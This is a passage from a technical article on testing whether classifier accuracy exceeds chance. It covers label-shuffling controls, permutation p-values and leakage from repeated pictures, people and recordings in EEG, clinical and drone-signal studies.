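|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection uses the test items' labels | Can detect | Can detect | Cannot detect |
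| Tuning uses the test items' labels | Can detect | Can detect | Cannot detect |
| Copies of one example are in both sets | Can detect, if the copies share a null label | Cannot detect | Cannot detect |
| The researcher has miscalculated the chance level | Can detect | Can detect | Can detect |

The first two columns apply when the researcher shuffles the labels before the faulty step and then reruns that step. In cross-validation, where each example is held out for testing in turn, shuffling only the training labels means making a new shuffle and repeating the selection and tuning in every round.

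Shuffling only the training labels doesn't reveal examples that appear in both the training and test sets. The training copy has a null label and the test copy has its real one, so recognising the copy doesn't help the classifier predict the test label. The same is true when the same picture or person appears in both sets.

Results from shuffling only the training labels can also vary widely when the real classes differ strongly. Suppose one measurement separates sick from healthy people perfectly. A simple classifier trained on random labels may happen to label high values "sick" or "healthy". It will match nearly all the real test labels in one case and almost none in the other. Accuracy averages 50% over many shuffles, but a single run might score close to 100% even if the pipeline has no fault. If the researcher shuffles the test labels as well, both null classes contain sick and healthy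 people, and every run scores closer to 50%.

### Steps that never see the labels

Machine learning guides often warn against computing scaling averages or principal components (the combinations of features that vary most) on the whole data set before splitting it. These steps do use the test items, but a null run with a fresh label for each example will usually show no effect from them.

The reason is that such a step gives the same output whatever the labels are. The researcher draws the null labels without looking at the measurements, so the labels are unrelated to the scaled measurements as well as the original ones. The test items can influence the scaling, but they carry no information about their own null labels. Expected accuracy therefore stays at chance however many times the researcher repeats the control. With real labels, the step could still change the score, because the measurements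 may be related to the classes. It could also do so when labels are fixed per person or picture, because scaling can make one person's recordings easier to recognise.

Some pipeline steps use the labels in ways that aren't obvious. In *Ubiquitous Neocortical Decoding of Tactile Input Patterns*, Enander, Spanne and colleagues (2019) recorded single neurons in anaesthetised rats while delivering eight patterns of electrical pulses to a digit of the forepaw. They tried to decode the pattern from the timing of each neuron's spikes, with chance accuracy at 12.5%. Accuracy averaged 18.0% for neurons in the brain's main touch area and 15.9% for neurons elsewhere. With shuffled labels, it was 12.5% and 12.6%.

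Before decoding, Enander and colleagues divided each neuron's responses into time windows. To place the windows, they grouped all the responses by pattern, drew an activity curve for each pattern and looked for peaks and dips. They also excluded neurons whose curves lacked strong enough peaks. Both steps used the real pattern labels of responses that later served as test data. By their description, they shuffled the labels only after placing the windows, just before each split into training and test data. The bias from this may well be small, since they used one set of windows for all eight patterns. Their control would have measured it if they had shuffled the labels before drawing the curves.

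The control did cover a later step, in which Enander and colleagues combined recorded responses in groups of ten to make composite responses. They did this separately for the training and test data. If they had combined the responses before splitting the data, parts of the same response could have ended up in both sets.

### How much each kind of leakage matters

Roth compared different kinds of leakage on 2,047 two-class data sets, all tables of numbers or categories. For each kind, Roth ran a correct analysis and one with a single deliberate fault, and compared their AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen member of the target class a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other class, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the average increase in AUC on the real labels. Roth did not use null labels, so the last column is based on the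 reasoning above.

| Fault | Average increase in AUC | Would a full null run tend to score above chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling with all rows | 0.000 | No |
| Principal components from all rows | 0.001 | No |
| Feature selection with all rows, fewer features than rows | 0.001 | Yes, slightly |
| Feature selection with all rows, more than one feature per ten rows | 0.018 | Yes |
| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | 0.008 | Yes |
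| Target encoding with all rows | 0.021 | Yes |
| Best of ten settings on the test set | 0.040 | Yes |
| Best of ten random seeds | 0.045 | Yes |

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of the examples in it. If a postcode occurs only once, the encoded value is that example's own label.

The seed result depends heavily on the classifier. In a separate experiment, Roth found that picking the best of ten seeds gave an increase of 0.016 for random forests, whose training involves random choices, and no increase for logistic regression, which produced the same model every time.

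The increase also depends on the amount of data. With 50 rows, picking the best of ten settings added 0.115 and picking the best of ten seeds added 0.137. With 10,000 rows, these increases fell to 0.039 and 0.005. Roth attributes most of the remaining 0.039 to real differences between algorithms, because the correct analysis picked a setting at random while the faulty one picked the best. On null labels, no setting is better than another, so a null run measures only the part of the increase due to luck.

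The low figures for feature selection are consistent with the microarray studies, which had far more features relative to samples. Roth's data sets had a median of 18 features and 1,901 rows, while the colon data have 32 genes per sample and the simulated profiles had 300 per sample. Even in Roth's collection, the increase reached 0.10 in some data sets with about as many features as rows. Roth also tested mainly six standard algorithms and did not study images, text or neural networks, so the ranking may not hold for brain recordings or probes.

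Researchers should not subtract a null run's excess accuracy from the real score to correct it. A classifier that detects a real difference has less room to gain from leakage than one that starts at chance. In the colon data, choosing genes using all the samples lowered the support vector machine's error by 10 to 15 percentage points on the real labels. On shuffled labels, it lowered the error by at least 30 points with eight genes and by about 40 with 128.

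## Deciding whether the accuracy is above chance

Suppose a program classifies 40 test items, 20 from each class, by flipping a coin. It gets 20 right on average, but by luck it gets at least 25 right 7.7% of the time and at least 26 right 4.0% of the time. A researcher who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm therefore needs at least 26 correct answers, or 65%, before concluding that a classifier beats guessing.

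These figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the number of successes in a series of independent attempts that all have the same chance of success. With n test items and K classes, a guesser gets at least z right with probability Σ (n choose i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(n−i), summed from i = z to n. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, use this formula to tabulate the accuracy that a classifier has to exceed. Adding one correct answer to their 5% thresholds gives the lowest passing scores:

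| Test items | Two classes | Four classes | Eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 9 (45%) | 6 (30%) |
| 40 | 26 (65%) | 16 (40%) | 10 (25%) |
| 100 | 59 (59%) | 33 (33%) | 19 (19%) |
| 500 | 269 (53.8%) | 142 (28.4%) | 76 (15.2%) |

Combrisson and Jerbi also generated 100 data sets of pure noise, divided each at random into two or four classes, and cross-validated three common types of classifier on them. With fewer than 100 examples, accuracy sometimes reached 70% for two classes and 50% for four. Using five folds instead of ten made little difference, and leaving out one example at a time made the scores more variable. Repeating the cross-validation 20 times barely helped. Repetition averages out the effect of how the examples are split, but the examples stay the same, so any accidental difference between the classes remains.

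They also tested real brain recordings from four epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the brain. They labelled the activity just before each event in a movement task with the event that followed, which the patient could not have known. With few trials, accuracy differed from chance by about as much as it had with noise.

An accuracy well above chance is uncertain too. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) reports that cross-validated accuracy in small samples has a 5% chance of being at least ten percentage points too high and a 5% chance of being at least ten too low.

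### The permutation p-value

The formula above assumes independent predictions and the same chance of success on every item. A permutation test replaces these assumptions with one about the labels. The researcher relabels the data m times and reruns the pipeline each time. The resulting m scores form the *null distribution*. If b of them are at least as high as the score with the real labels, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

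Suppose the real accuracy is 65%, and 3 of 99 relabellings reach 65%. The p-value is then 4/100, or 0.04. If none of them reaches 65%, the p-value is 1/100, the lowest value that 99 relabellings can give.

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling. If the real labels mean nothing, the real labelling and the 99 relabellings are equally likely to score highest, so the real one will come first by luck one time in 100. In those cases, b/m would give a p-value of zero, which would wrongly imply that luck could not have produced the result. With only 19 relabellings, this would happen one time in 20. In the *MegNIST* study, none of the 100,000 shuffles matched the real score, so the p-value is 1/100,001.

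A small m also makes the p-value imprecise. If 5% of all possible relabellings score at least as well as the real labels, a test with 99 of them will usually give a p-value between 0.02 and 0.10. With 9,999, the range narrows to about 0.046 to 0.054.

Running more relabellings cannot reduce the lowest possible p-value if only a few different labellings exist. Wadduwage and colleagues note that with M possible labellings the p-value cannot be lower than 1/M. With two classes of equal size the limit is usually twice that, because swapping the class names leaves the accuracy unchanged. Three patients and three healthy people allow 20 labellings, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Such a study cannot reach the 5% level, however many recordings it has per person. With four patients and four healthy people, the limit is 2/70, or 0.029.

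Researchers can use any score in a permutation test, and accuracy is often a weak choice. In simulations, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (*Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, 2021) found that testing a classifier's accuracy can miss differences between two populations that an ordinary statistical test would detect. One reason is that accuracy can take only certain values. With 40 items, the highest achievable false alarm rate that doesn't exceed 5% is 4.0%. Someone who only wants to know whether two populations differ may be better off without a classifier. But a null-label control should use the score the study reports, because it tests the pipeline that produced that score.

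### When shuffling is fair

The permutation test assumes *exchangeability*, which means that if the labels are meaningless, the data are just as likely to arise with shuffled labels as with the labels in their actual order. The rank of the real labelling among the shuffled ones is then due to chance alone.

Label shuffling fails when examples come in groups and the researcher shuffles the labels of individual examples. For example, if four patients and four healthy people each provide ten recordings, there are about 10^23 ways to label 40 of the 80 recordings "patient". Only 70 of these, including the real labelling, give all of a person's recordings the same label, so a random shuffle almost never does. A classifier that only recognises people can therefore get a small p-value. Chaibub Neto and colleagues described this limitation.

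In *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in EEG data from 19 people who each memorised strings of digits and letters in two sessions. Within each session, a classifier predicted from a single response whether the person had just seen a digit or a letter. Accuracy averaged 54.2%. When the researchers shuffled individual responses, accuracy was significant at the 5% level in 16 of the 38 sessions.

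But each session used only ten digits and ten letters, with repeated responses to each, so the classifier may have recognised individual symbols, as Kilgallen and colleagues' classifiers did with pictures. Jamalabadi and colleagues therefore built null classes, each with five digits and five letters, and kept all responses to a symbol in the same class. Average accuracy on these classes was 50.9%, slightly but reliably above chance, and only 11 sessions remained significant.

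The effect was much larger when each class came from a different group of people. In a second experiment, the same team took 30 responses to faces from each of ten people and 30 responses to houses from each of ten others. A classifier distinguished the two kinds of response with 82.4% accuracy. The researchers then made null classes that each contained five people from the face group and five from the house group. Across 1,000 such relabellings, accuracy averaged 78.5%, and 90% of the scores lay between 74.6% and 82.2%. The real score was barely significant (p < 0.045).

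Even that p-value may be too favourable, because the researchers used only balanced relabellings. Hemerik and Goeman explain that a permutation test needs a closed set of shuffles, meaning that applying any two in a row gives another shuffle in the set. The set of relabellings is then the same whichever member the researcher starts from, so the real labelling is an ordinary member. Balanced shuffles are not closed, because two in a row can restore the original labels, which are not a balanced relabelling. Hemerik and Goeman warn that tests based on balanced shuffles tend to give far too many false positives. Barber and Ramdas proved a more reassuring limit of twice the intended rate, but even a doubling would matter for a p-value this close to 0.05.

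### Two questions about one null distribution

Researchers use the p-value to judge whether accuracy is higher with the real labels than with the null labels. They can also compare the average of the null distribution with the chance level, and only this second comparison can reveal a faulty pipeline.

In the faces and houses experiment, the classifier was more accurate with the real labels than with the null labels, so there is some evidence that the responses differ between faces and houses. But it still averaged 78.5% on the null labels, where chance is 50%, so it could do well just by recognising people. It could not have averaged 78.5% on them if the researchers had tested it only on people who were not in the training data. A report that gave only the accuracy and the p-value would leave out the high accuracy on null labels. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found similarly shifted null distributions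 in patient data.

A large p-value can come from a faulty pipeline or a sound one. In the earlier example with 5,000 noise features, choosing features before cross-validation gave about 99% accuracy on both real and null labels. The p-value would be large because the real labels do no better than the null ones, but it would be just as large for a sound pipeline that scored 50% on both. The two cases differ in their average null score, which is about 99% for the faulty pipeline and 50% for the sound one.

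To decide whether that average differs from chance, researchers can calculate its standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the null scores by the square root of the number of relabellings. This formula works even though the recordings stay the same, because each set of labels is drawn independently at random. If 100 relabellings have a standard deviation of eight points, the standard error is 0.8 points, and an average of 53% is clearly above a chance level of 50%. A single null run at 53% would be weak evidence, because it is less than half a standard deviation above chance.

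Ojala and Garriga proposed two tests, both of which concern the real labels. The first shuffles the labels to test whether the classifier has found a real connection between the data and the classes. The second keeps the labels and shuffles each feature's values separately among examples of the same class. This preserves how each feature differs between the classes but destroys any relationship between features within a class.

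As an example of what the second test detects, suppose two measurements are either both high or both low in class A, while in class B one is high and the other low. Each measurement is high half the time in both classes, so neither is useful alone, but together they identify the class perfectly. After the within-class shuffle, all four combinations are equally common in both classes, and accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%. If each measurement were instead informative on its own and independent of the other within each class, the shuffle would make no difference.

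Ojala and Garriga found on real and synthetic data that the second test clearly shows whether a classifier exploits such dependence. Even an excellent classifier can have a large p-value in this test. Such a value suggests that the classifier gains nothing from combinations of features, so a simpler method that treats each feature separately might do as well. Because the second test keeps the real labels, accuracy should often remain above chance, which is not a sign of leakage.

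### Why cross-validated scores are not binomial

The binomial formula applies to a classifier trained once and scored on separate, independent items. In cross-validation, every example is a test item in one round and a training item in all the others. An unusual example can therefore cause errors on many other examples, so the errors are not independent and the total number correct usually varies more than the formula predicts.

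Ali and Olivetti, in *Classification-based Tests for Neuroimaging Data Analysis*, simulated data sets of 10 to 100 examples in which the two classes came from the same distribution. A binomial test on the cross-validated score gave false alarms more than the intended 5% of the time, and the excess grew with the number of folds. The binomial test also missed fewer real differences than a permutation test, which they present as a trade-off. But any test misses fewer real differences if it gives positive results more often, so this does not show that the binomial test makes better use of the data.

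Combrisson and Jerbi found a smaller problem on their noise data, where the thresholds from 10,000 permutations were close to the binomial ones and slightly stricter for small samples. They cite a proof by Kohavi that cross-validated scores are binomial if the classifier is stable, meaning that leaving out a fold does not change its predictions. Classifiers with many features and few examples are rarely that stable, and Ali and Olivetti's main simulations used 200 features. The rule in lecture slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health is to use a binomial test without cross-validation and a permutation test with it.

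Some researchers instead run a t-test on the scores from the separate folds, for example to compare two models. The t-test assumes these scores are independent. If the correlation between folds is ρ and each score has variance σ², the average of ten scores has variance σ²(1 + 9ρ)/10, but the t-test estimates it as σ²(1 − ρ)/10. A correlation of 0.1 makes the true variance 2.1 times the estimate, which raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 15%.

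*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues) examined 210 studies from leading journals that compared models using scores from separate folds. Of these, 97% used a test that ignores the dependence between folds. In simulations with ten folds, such tests gave false alarms 19% of the time on average. Repeating the cross-validation with new splits pushed the rate towards 100%, because each repetition gives the t-test more scores but adds no new examples. A researcher who uses a t-test to compare real and null accuracy fold by fold makes the same mistake.

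### Scores below chance

Cross-validation can also push accuracy below chance. The simplest case is a classifier that ignores the input and predicts the most common class in its training data. Suppose there are 20 examples of class A and 20 of class B, and the researcher leaves out one at a time. When the test example is an A, the training data contain 19 As and 20 Bs, so the classifier predicts B. For the same reason, it predicts A whenever the test example is a B, so it gets all 40 examples wrong.

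A classifier that always predicted the *less* common class would be right all 40 times, again without using the input. In both cases, the balance of the training labels reveals the test label. Larger folds weaken this effect but do not remove it. With ten random folds of four examples each, the majority-vote classifier averages 32% accuracy. Putting two As and two Bs in every fold removes the effect, because the training data then always contain 18 of each.

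A related effect on the measurements can occur even when the class counts are equal. *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) traces it to the way cross-validation divides a fixed sample. For example, if a class has twelve examples and the four held out average 0.6 above the mean of all twelve, the remaining eight must average 0.3 below it. When the two classes have almost the same overall mean, the class with the higher training average therefore has the lower test average, and the classifier learns the difference in the wrong direction in fold after fold.

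In a blog post about the paper, Jo Etzel (2016) illustrates this with two classes of twelve random numbers each, with true means of 0.1 and −0.1. In one of the three folds, the class with the higher average in the training examples has the lower average in the test examples. A classifier that sets its boundary midway between the two training averages gets only one of that fold's eight test examples right.

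Averaged over many noise data sets with balanced folds, accuracy is still 50%, because new examples in a test fold are independent of the training examples. Accuracy is far below 50% on data sets with nearly equal class means, so it must average somewhat above 50% on the rest. Jamalabadi and colleagues found this skewed distribution, with a long tail of low accuracies and a peak slightly above chance, in small samples with weak effects. A standard test that assumes a symmetrical distribution can therefore give misleading results, so they recommend reporting p-values from randomisation tests instead.

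They also found that using two folds generally detects weak effects better than using many, although it gives lower accuracies. In Ali and Olivetti's simulations, more folds worked better but produced more false alarms. Since the advice conflicts, researchers should at least choose the number of folds before seeing any scores.

Etzel advises treating below-chance accuracy as a sign of poor performance or an error, not as a discovery about the brain. A reader of the post described a classifier of responses to two sounds that scored about 30% on the real labels and 50% on shuffled ones. Etzel suspected mislabelled data or an uneven mix of sounds in the folds. A counterbalanced experiment, like the one Görgen and colleagues constructed, can produce the same result, because shuffling individual trials breaks the counterbalancing that causes the low score.

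### Unequal classes and many models

When classes differ in size, a test against 50% can be badly wrong. Suppose 36 of 40 test items come from healthy people and four from patients. A classifier that always answers "healthy" scores 90%, and the binomial formula for two equal classes gives a score that high a probability of less than one in ten million. A permutation test gives the right answer because, however the researcher shuffles the labels, 36 of them are still "healthy" and the classifier still scores 90%. Every relabelling therefore ties with the real labels, and the p-value is 1. Wadduwage and colleagues also point out that unequal classes can inflate accuracy, but that the null distribution has the same imbalance.

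Researchers can also report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies in each class. If a classifier ignores the input and answers "healthy" for a share q of the people, it correctly classifies on average a share q of the healthy people and 1 − q of the patients. These shares average 50% whatever q is, so it is easy to see whether null scores centre on chance. But the score is noisier, because the four patients count as much as the 36 healthy people. For a coin-flipping classifier, the standard error is 13 points, compared with eight points for 20 people in each class.

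Testing several models raises the chance that at least one will pass by luck. If ten coin-flipping classifiers each label the same 40 items independently, at least one reaches 26 correct 34% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of models. With 50 models, a 5% risk becomes 0.1% for each model, and the passing score for 40 items rises from 26 to 31. In a permutation test, the researcher would need at least 999 relabellings to get a p-value as low as 0.001.

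This correction is stricter than necessary when the models make similar mistakes. A permutation test can account for this similarity. For each relabelling, the researcher runs all the models on the same null labels and keeps only the highest score. The researcher then compares the best real score with these highest null scores and calculates the p-value as (b + 1)/(m + 1), as before. If the models are nearly identical, the highest null score is only slightly higher than a typical one, so the correction is small.

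Boulesteix and Strobl followed this logic when they compared the best of 124 variants on real and shuffled labels, though they did so to describe the bias and not as a formal test. With 20 shuffles per data set, the p-value could not have fallen below 1/21, or about 0.048.

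## Repeated pictures, people and recordings

Kilgallen and colleagues tested 14 classifiers on the 72-picture EEG data to find out how much classifiers gain from recognising individual pictures. Eight came from seven papers that had used the same recordings to decode the real categories, and the other six are standard methods.

### One classifier, two test sets

Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2024), in *Repeated Exemplar Leakage in EEG Category Decoding*, tested the effect of repeated pictures by running the pipeline twice with each of six classifiers, once with every picture in both the training and test data and once with whole pictures held out. Each run trains its own classifiers, and some of the difference in accuracy may come from that. In 2025 the same researchers instead trained each classifier once and scored it on both kinds of test data, which they call paired cross-validation.

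For the six real categories, each of twelve rounds divides a viewer's 5,184 responses like this:

| | 66 familiar pictures | 6 new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 66 responses to each picture | Training (4,356 responses) | Test on new pictures (396) |
| The other 6 responses to each picture | Test on familiar pictures (396) | Unused (36) |

The six new pictures include one from each category, and every picture is new in exactly one round. The same classifier labels both test sets, so the main difference between them is whether its training data included those pictures. For the twelve arbitrary sets, the procedure holds out one picture from each set and trains on the other 60.

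The tuning may have exaggerated the difference. Kilgallen and colleagues chose each classifier's settings by testing them on spare training responses to pictures the classifier had already seen. This favours settings that recognise pictures well. Settings chosen on held-out pictures might have worked better on new ones.

### Accuracy on familiar and new pictures

The table gives average accuracy for eight of the 14 classifiers. The first three are neural networks from the affected papers, and the original study of these recordings used LDA (linear discriminant analysis). kNN (k-nearest neighbours) gives each response the most common label among the training responses most like it.

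| Classifier | Real categories, familiar pictures | Real categories, new pictures | Arbitrary sets, familiar pictures | Arbitrary sets, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADCNN | 51.3% | 43.3% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| EEGCT-Slim | 50.2% | 42.8% | 16.6% | 8.2% |
| AW1DCNN | 49.0% | 42.3% | 15.3% | 8.4% |
| EEGNet | 49.2% | 42.9% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Logistic regression | 43.8% | 38.1% | 14.7% | 8.3% |
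| DeepConvNet | 43.5% | 38.9% | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| LDA | 39.8% | 35.4% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| kNN | 25.5% | 24.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Chance | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

On familiar pictures, the 14 classifiers predicted the arbitrary sets with 9.9% to 19.5% accuracy. All were significantly above chance after correction for the number of tests, except DeepConvNet, which was significant only before the correction. On new pictures, accuracy was between 8.2% and 8.8%, and no classifier was significantly above chance.

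Kilgallen and colleagues give the chance level as 8.25%, but 1/12 is 8.33%. The error doesn't affect their conclusions. For every classifier they report as significant on familiar pictures, the 95% confidence interval starts at 8.51% or higher. On new pictures, no classifier was significantly above 8.25%, so none would be significantly above 8.33% either.

For the real categories, every classifier was less accurate on new pictures, by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points. All stayed well above the 16.7% chance level, and each kept at least 77% of its margin over it. The results on the arbitrary sets show that the classifiers could recognise pictures, but this does not rule out that they had also learned something about faces or fruit.

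The null result is also a poor guide to how much the real accuracy was inflated. With arbitrary sets, ADCNN was 11.0 points more accurate on familiar pictures than on new ones, but with real categories the gap was only 7.9 points. For LDA, the gap was smaller with arbitrary sets (2.1 points) than with real categories (4.5 points). To measure the inflation, researchers need to test the real categories on new pictures.

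### How often the classifier must recognise a picture

A classifier can reach 19.5% without being good at recognising pictures. Suppose it names the right picture with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other 71 at random, then looks up which set the named picture belongs to. Five of the other 71 pictures are in the right set, so its expected accuracy is:

q + (1 − q) × 5/71

If the classifier is only guessing, q is 1/72 and the accuracy is 1/12, as it should be. An accuracy of 19.5% requires q to be 13.4%. In the paired procedure the classifier trained on only 60 pictures, five from each set, so the fraction becomes 4/59 and q rises slightly to 13.6%. The classifier would have to recognise the picture in about one response out of seven.

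This is only an illustration, because real mistakes aren't random. Kaneshiro, Perreau Guimaraes and colleagues, who made the recordings, trained a classifier to identify individual pictures (*A Representational Similarity Analysis of the Dynamics of Object Processing*, 2015). When it got a human face wrong, it most often chose another human face. Each arbitrary set contains one picture from each category, so mistaking one face for another always leads to the wrong set. If every mistake stayed within a category, q would have to be 19.5%.

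Kaneshiro and colleagues' classifier identified the right picture 14.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% by guessing. If its mistakes were random, looking up the set of each picture it chose would give the right set about 20.5% of the time. The LDA classifier in the table uses the same basic method but was trained only on set labels. It scored 10.9%, which corresponds to a q of 4.4%. It probably scored lower partly because it needed a single rule for each set of six unrelated pictures, which is harder to learn than a rule for one picture.

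### More pictures in each set

Classifiers can still score above chance when each class contains more pictures, even though they have more to memorise. In *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, Kilgallen and colleagues also tested six classifiers on the larger collection described earlier, which had five arbitrary sets of 23 objects and 80 responses to each object. Accuracy ranged from 22.1% for kNN to 30.6% for DeepConvNet, where chance is 20%.

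With 115 objects, 22 of the 114 wrong answers fall in the right set. An accuracy of 30.6% then requires q to be 13.9%, close to the figure for the best classifier on the 72 pictures. Each object had 80 responses, so the classifiers had plenty of examples of each.

This second result is less secure than the first. Recognition of individual objects is the likely explanation, but the researchers didn't check it by testing the classifiers on new objects. They also ran a t-test on 100 fold scores, ten from each viewer, as if the scores were independent. In 2025 they avoided this error by averaging the folds to get one score per viewer. DeepConvNet's ranking also changed, from the highest accuracy of the six classifiers on the arbitrary sets of the 72 pictures in 2024, at 16.7%, to the lowest of all 14 in 2025.

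The larger collection comes with separate training and test sets that share no pictures, so researchers who keep to that split avoid the problem. Kilgallen and colleagues used only the test set because it was the part with repeated pictures.

### The papers that used these recordings

Kilgallen and colleagues identified 19 papers, including the original study, that decode categories from the 72-picture recordings. They counted 18 that trained and tested classifiers on responses to the same pictures, though their abstract gives the number as 16. The remaining paper described its method in too little detail to tell. In two of the 18, the same researchers recognised the risk, used only twelve responses to each picture and checked their results on other data sets, so the problem probably affected those two papers much less.

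Better models also gained more from the repeated pictures. Each extra point of accuracy on familiar pictures included 0.26 points of overestimation, so the real gain was about 0.74 points. The 2024 study that trained separate classifiers estimated the real gain at 0.66 points for each point above chance.

Kilgallen and colleagues' results do not support their statement that the later papers' advances over the original study seem to vanish once the confound is removed. On new pictures, the later models scored 39.8% to 43.3%, while the original method, LDA, scored 35.4%. The advance vanishes only if the later models' accuracy on new pictures is compared with the original study's published 40.7%, which was measured on familiar pictures.

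The repeated pictures also changed which categories looked easy to decode. Averaged over the classifiers, they inflated accuracy by 2.0 points for human faces and 7.7 points for inanimate objects. This matters for the original study, which used the classifier's mistakes to measure how similarly the brain responds to different categories. LDA separated fruit and vegetables from inanimate objects fairly well on familiar pictures, but on new ones it mistook one for the other almost as often as it classified them correctly.

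Even on familiar pictures, four of the eight models from the affected papers scored six to ten points below their published accuracy. The researchers had source code for only two of the eight, and it was incomplete, so some of the shortfall may come from their reconstructions. In most of the original papers, the models had also been tuned on the test data. When pictures repeat, this favours the settings that recognise pictures best.

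Kaneshiro and colleagues' classifier identified which of twelve human faces a viewer was looking at with 18.3% accuracy, where chance is 8.3%. If each of the twelve people had had a different star sign, the same result would have looked like 18.3% accuracy at decoding star signs. Kilgallen and colleagues point out that a journal that had published one of the affected papers would find it hard to reject a star-sign study for using the same method.

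The 2025 study, submitted to an IEEE journal, still seems to be available only as a preprint. Heinrich's master's thesis, *EEG Visual Object Decoding Under Controlled Protocols* (2026), offers some independent support. Heinrich surveys the field, finds that repeated stimuli and block designs often confound reported accuracy, and uses a new data set to show that both can measurably change the results.

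### Repetition that matters and repetition that does not

Some recent studies split the data by picture from the start. *Structure-Guided Diffusion Model for EEG-Based Visual Cognition Reconstruction* (2026), for example, keeps every test picture out of the training data. But researchers also have to decide what counts as the same picture.

*AVID* (2026), a brain-scan data set for studying mental images, shows why this is difficult. Its original split puts no individual item in both training and validation, but 66 of the 80 validation items share an identity with a training item, such as the same letter in another colour, position or case. The researchers therefore added a second split with no shared identities. All their reported reconstructions use the original split, so the effect of the shared identities is still unknown.

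Repeated material does not always inflate accuracy. *CoupleFlow* (2026) uses EEG to classify which of several competing voices a person is listening to. On two data sets, the researchers retrained every model with the same stories in the training and test data, but did not split any trial between the two. They conclude that shared stories do not inflate accuracy. Accuracy was inflated when parts of the same trial appeared in both the training and test data, because neighbouring stretches of EEG had the same label.

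The two findings are compatible because a repeated picture or recording helps a classifier only if it predicts the label. Each picture in the 72-picture data always has the same label. In the listening task, a person can follow a story in one trial and ignore it in another, so recognising the story doesn't necessarily reveal the label.

### People with many recordings

If a person's recordings are in both the training and test data, a classifier can predict their diagnosis by recognising them. In 2017, Saeb and colleagues therefore recommended keeping all of a person's recordings on the same side of the split. Little and colleagues objected that this could make accuracy look too low, because if patients differ greatly, the training data may contain nobody like the people in the test data. A drop in accuracy after splitting by person could therefore mean that the original score was too high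 or that the new one is too low.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues separated these explanations by shuffling the diagnoses among people while splitting the recordings at random, so that the same people appeared in the training and test data. They used iPhone recordings of voices and finger-tapping from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 men of the same ages without it. Each man had provided at least 100 recordings. The voice classifier had an AUC of 0.952 with the real diagnoses and a median AUC of 0.954 over 10,000 shuffles (p = 0.58), so it predicted random diagnoses as well as real ones.

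With whole people held out of training, the AUC with shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.5, and the real diagnoses did no better. The original 0.952 is therefore no evidence that the voice recordings reveal the disease. It shows only that a classifier can recognise 22 men by their voices, which is no use for diagnosis because anyone in the training data already has a diagnosis.

The tapping classifier also had a high AUC on shuffled diagnoses, but it did better on the real ones, with a p-value of 0.014. With people held out, the p-value was 0.055. The tapping data therefore seem to contain some information about the disease as well as about identity. The results varied widely depending on which people were held out, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues think the classifier had too few people to learn from. This makes Little and colleagues' concern reasonable, but a shortage of training data cannot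 explain an AUC of 0.954 on random diagnoses.

Adding people makes individuals harder to recognise. The researchers repeated the voice analysis with 42 people and then 240, who had provided fewer recordings each. The AUC fell on both real and shuffled diagnoses. The classifier didn't begin to do better on real diagnoses than on shuffled ones until there were 240 people, and even then the shuffled diagnoses gave an AUC far above 0.5 when recordings were split at random.

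They also simulated 20 people to find out what makes individuals recognisable. When people had different average measurements but the disease had no effect, random splitting gave an AUC of 0.89. Null scores also rose above chance when everyone had the same average but some people's measurements varied more than others'.

In another simulation, the disease affected the measurements, but people with the same diagnosis were otherwise alike. The classifier could therefore distinguish patients from healthy people, but not individuals within either group. Its median AUC on shuffled diagnoses was still 0.55. With 13 patients and seven healthy people, a shuffle usually makes the "patient" label more common in one group than in the other, so the classifier can partly predict the shuffled labels by detecting the disease. A small excess over chance on person-level null labels can therefore come from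 the disease. Balancing the shuffled labels across the two groups reduces this effect.

Holding out people is not enough if the classifier can identify a larger group, such as the data set a person came from. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested large models pre-trained on EEG. A simple classifier using any of these models' outputs could identify the data set a recording came from with an AUC of 1.000. When Zare shuffled the data set labels, the average AUC was between 0.488 and 0.506, so the evaluation alone did not produce the perfect score. If one data set supplies most of the patients and another most of the healthy people, a classifier could predict the diagnosis from the data set alone.

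### Drones and Cover's formula

Recordings can also be recognisable when no people or pictures are involved. Researchers train classifiers to identify a drone from the radio signals it exchanges with its operator. They usually cut a few long recordings into many short segments. Segments from one recording share the same radio path and the same background interference from Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, so a classifier can learn to recognise the recording. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) gives the same mechanism as one reason reported accuracies differ in imagined-speech decoding.

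Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, tested this on a public data set with four recordings of each of two drone models. Shulman measured macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that penalises missed cases and false alarms. Macro-F1 was 0.74 with segments split at random. With whole recordings held out, it was 0.46 in one analysis and 0.52 in another, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Shulman used the real drone labels, but with only eight recordings, a classifier could learn an arbitrary division of them in the same way.

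A formula published by Thomas Cover in 1965 gives the number of arbitrary divisions that a linear classifier can learn. Suppose a point in p dimensions represents each of N recordings, where p is the number of measurements. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. If the boundary passes through the origin and the points have no special alignment, the share of all two-class labellings that it can reproduce perfectly is:

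2^(1−N) × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to p − 1

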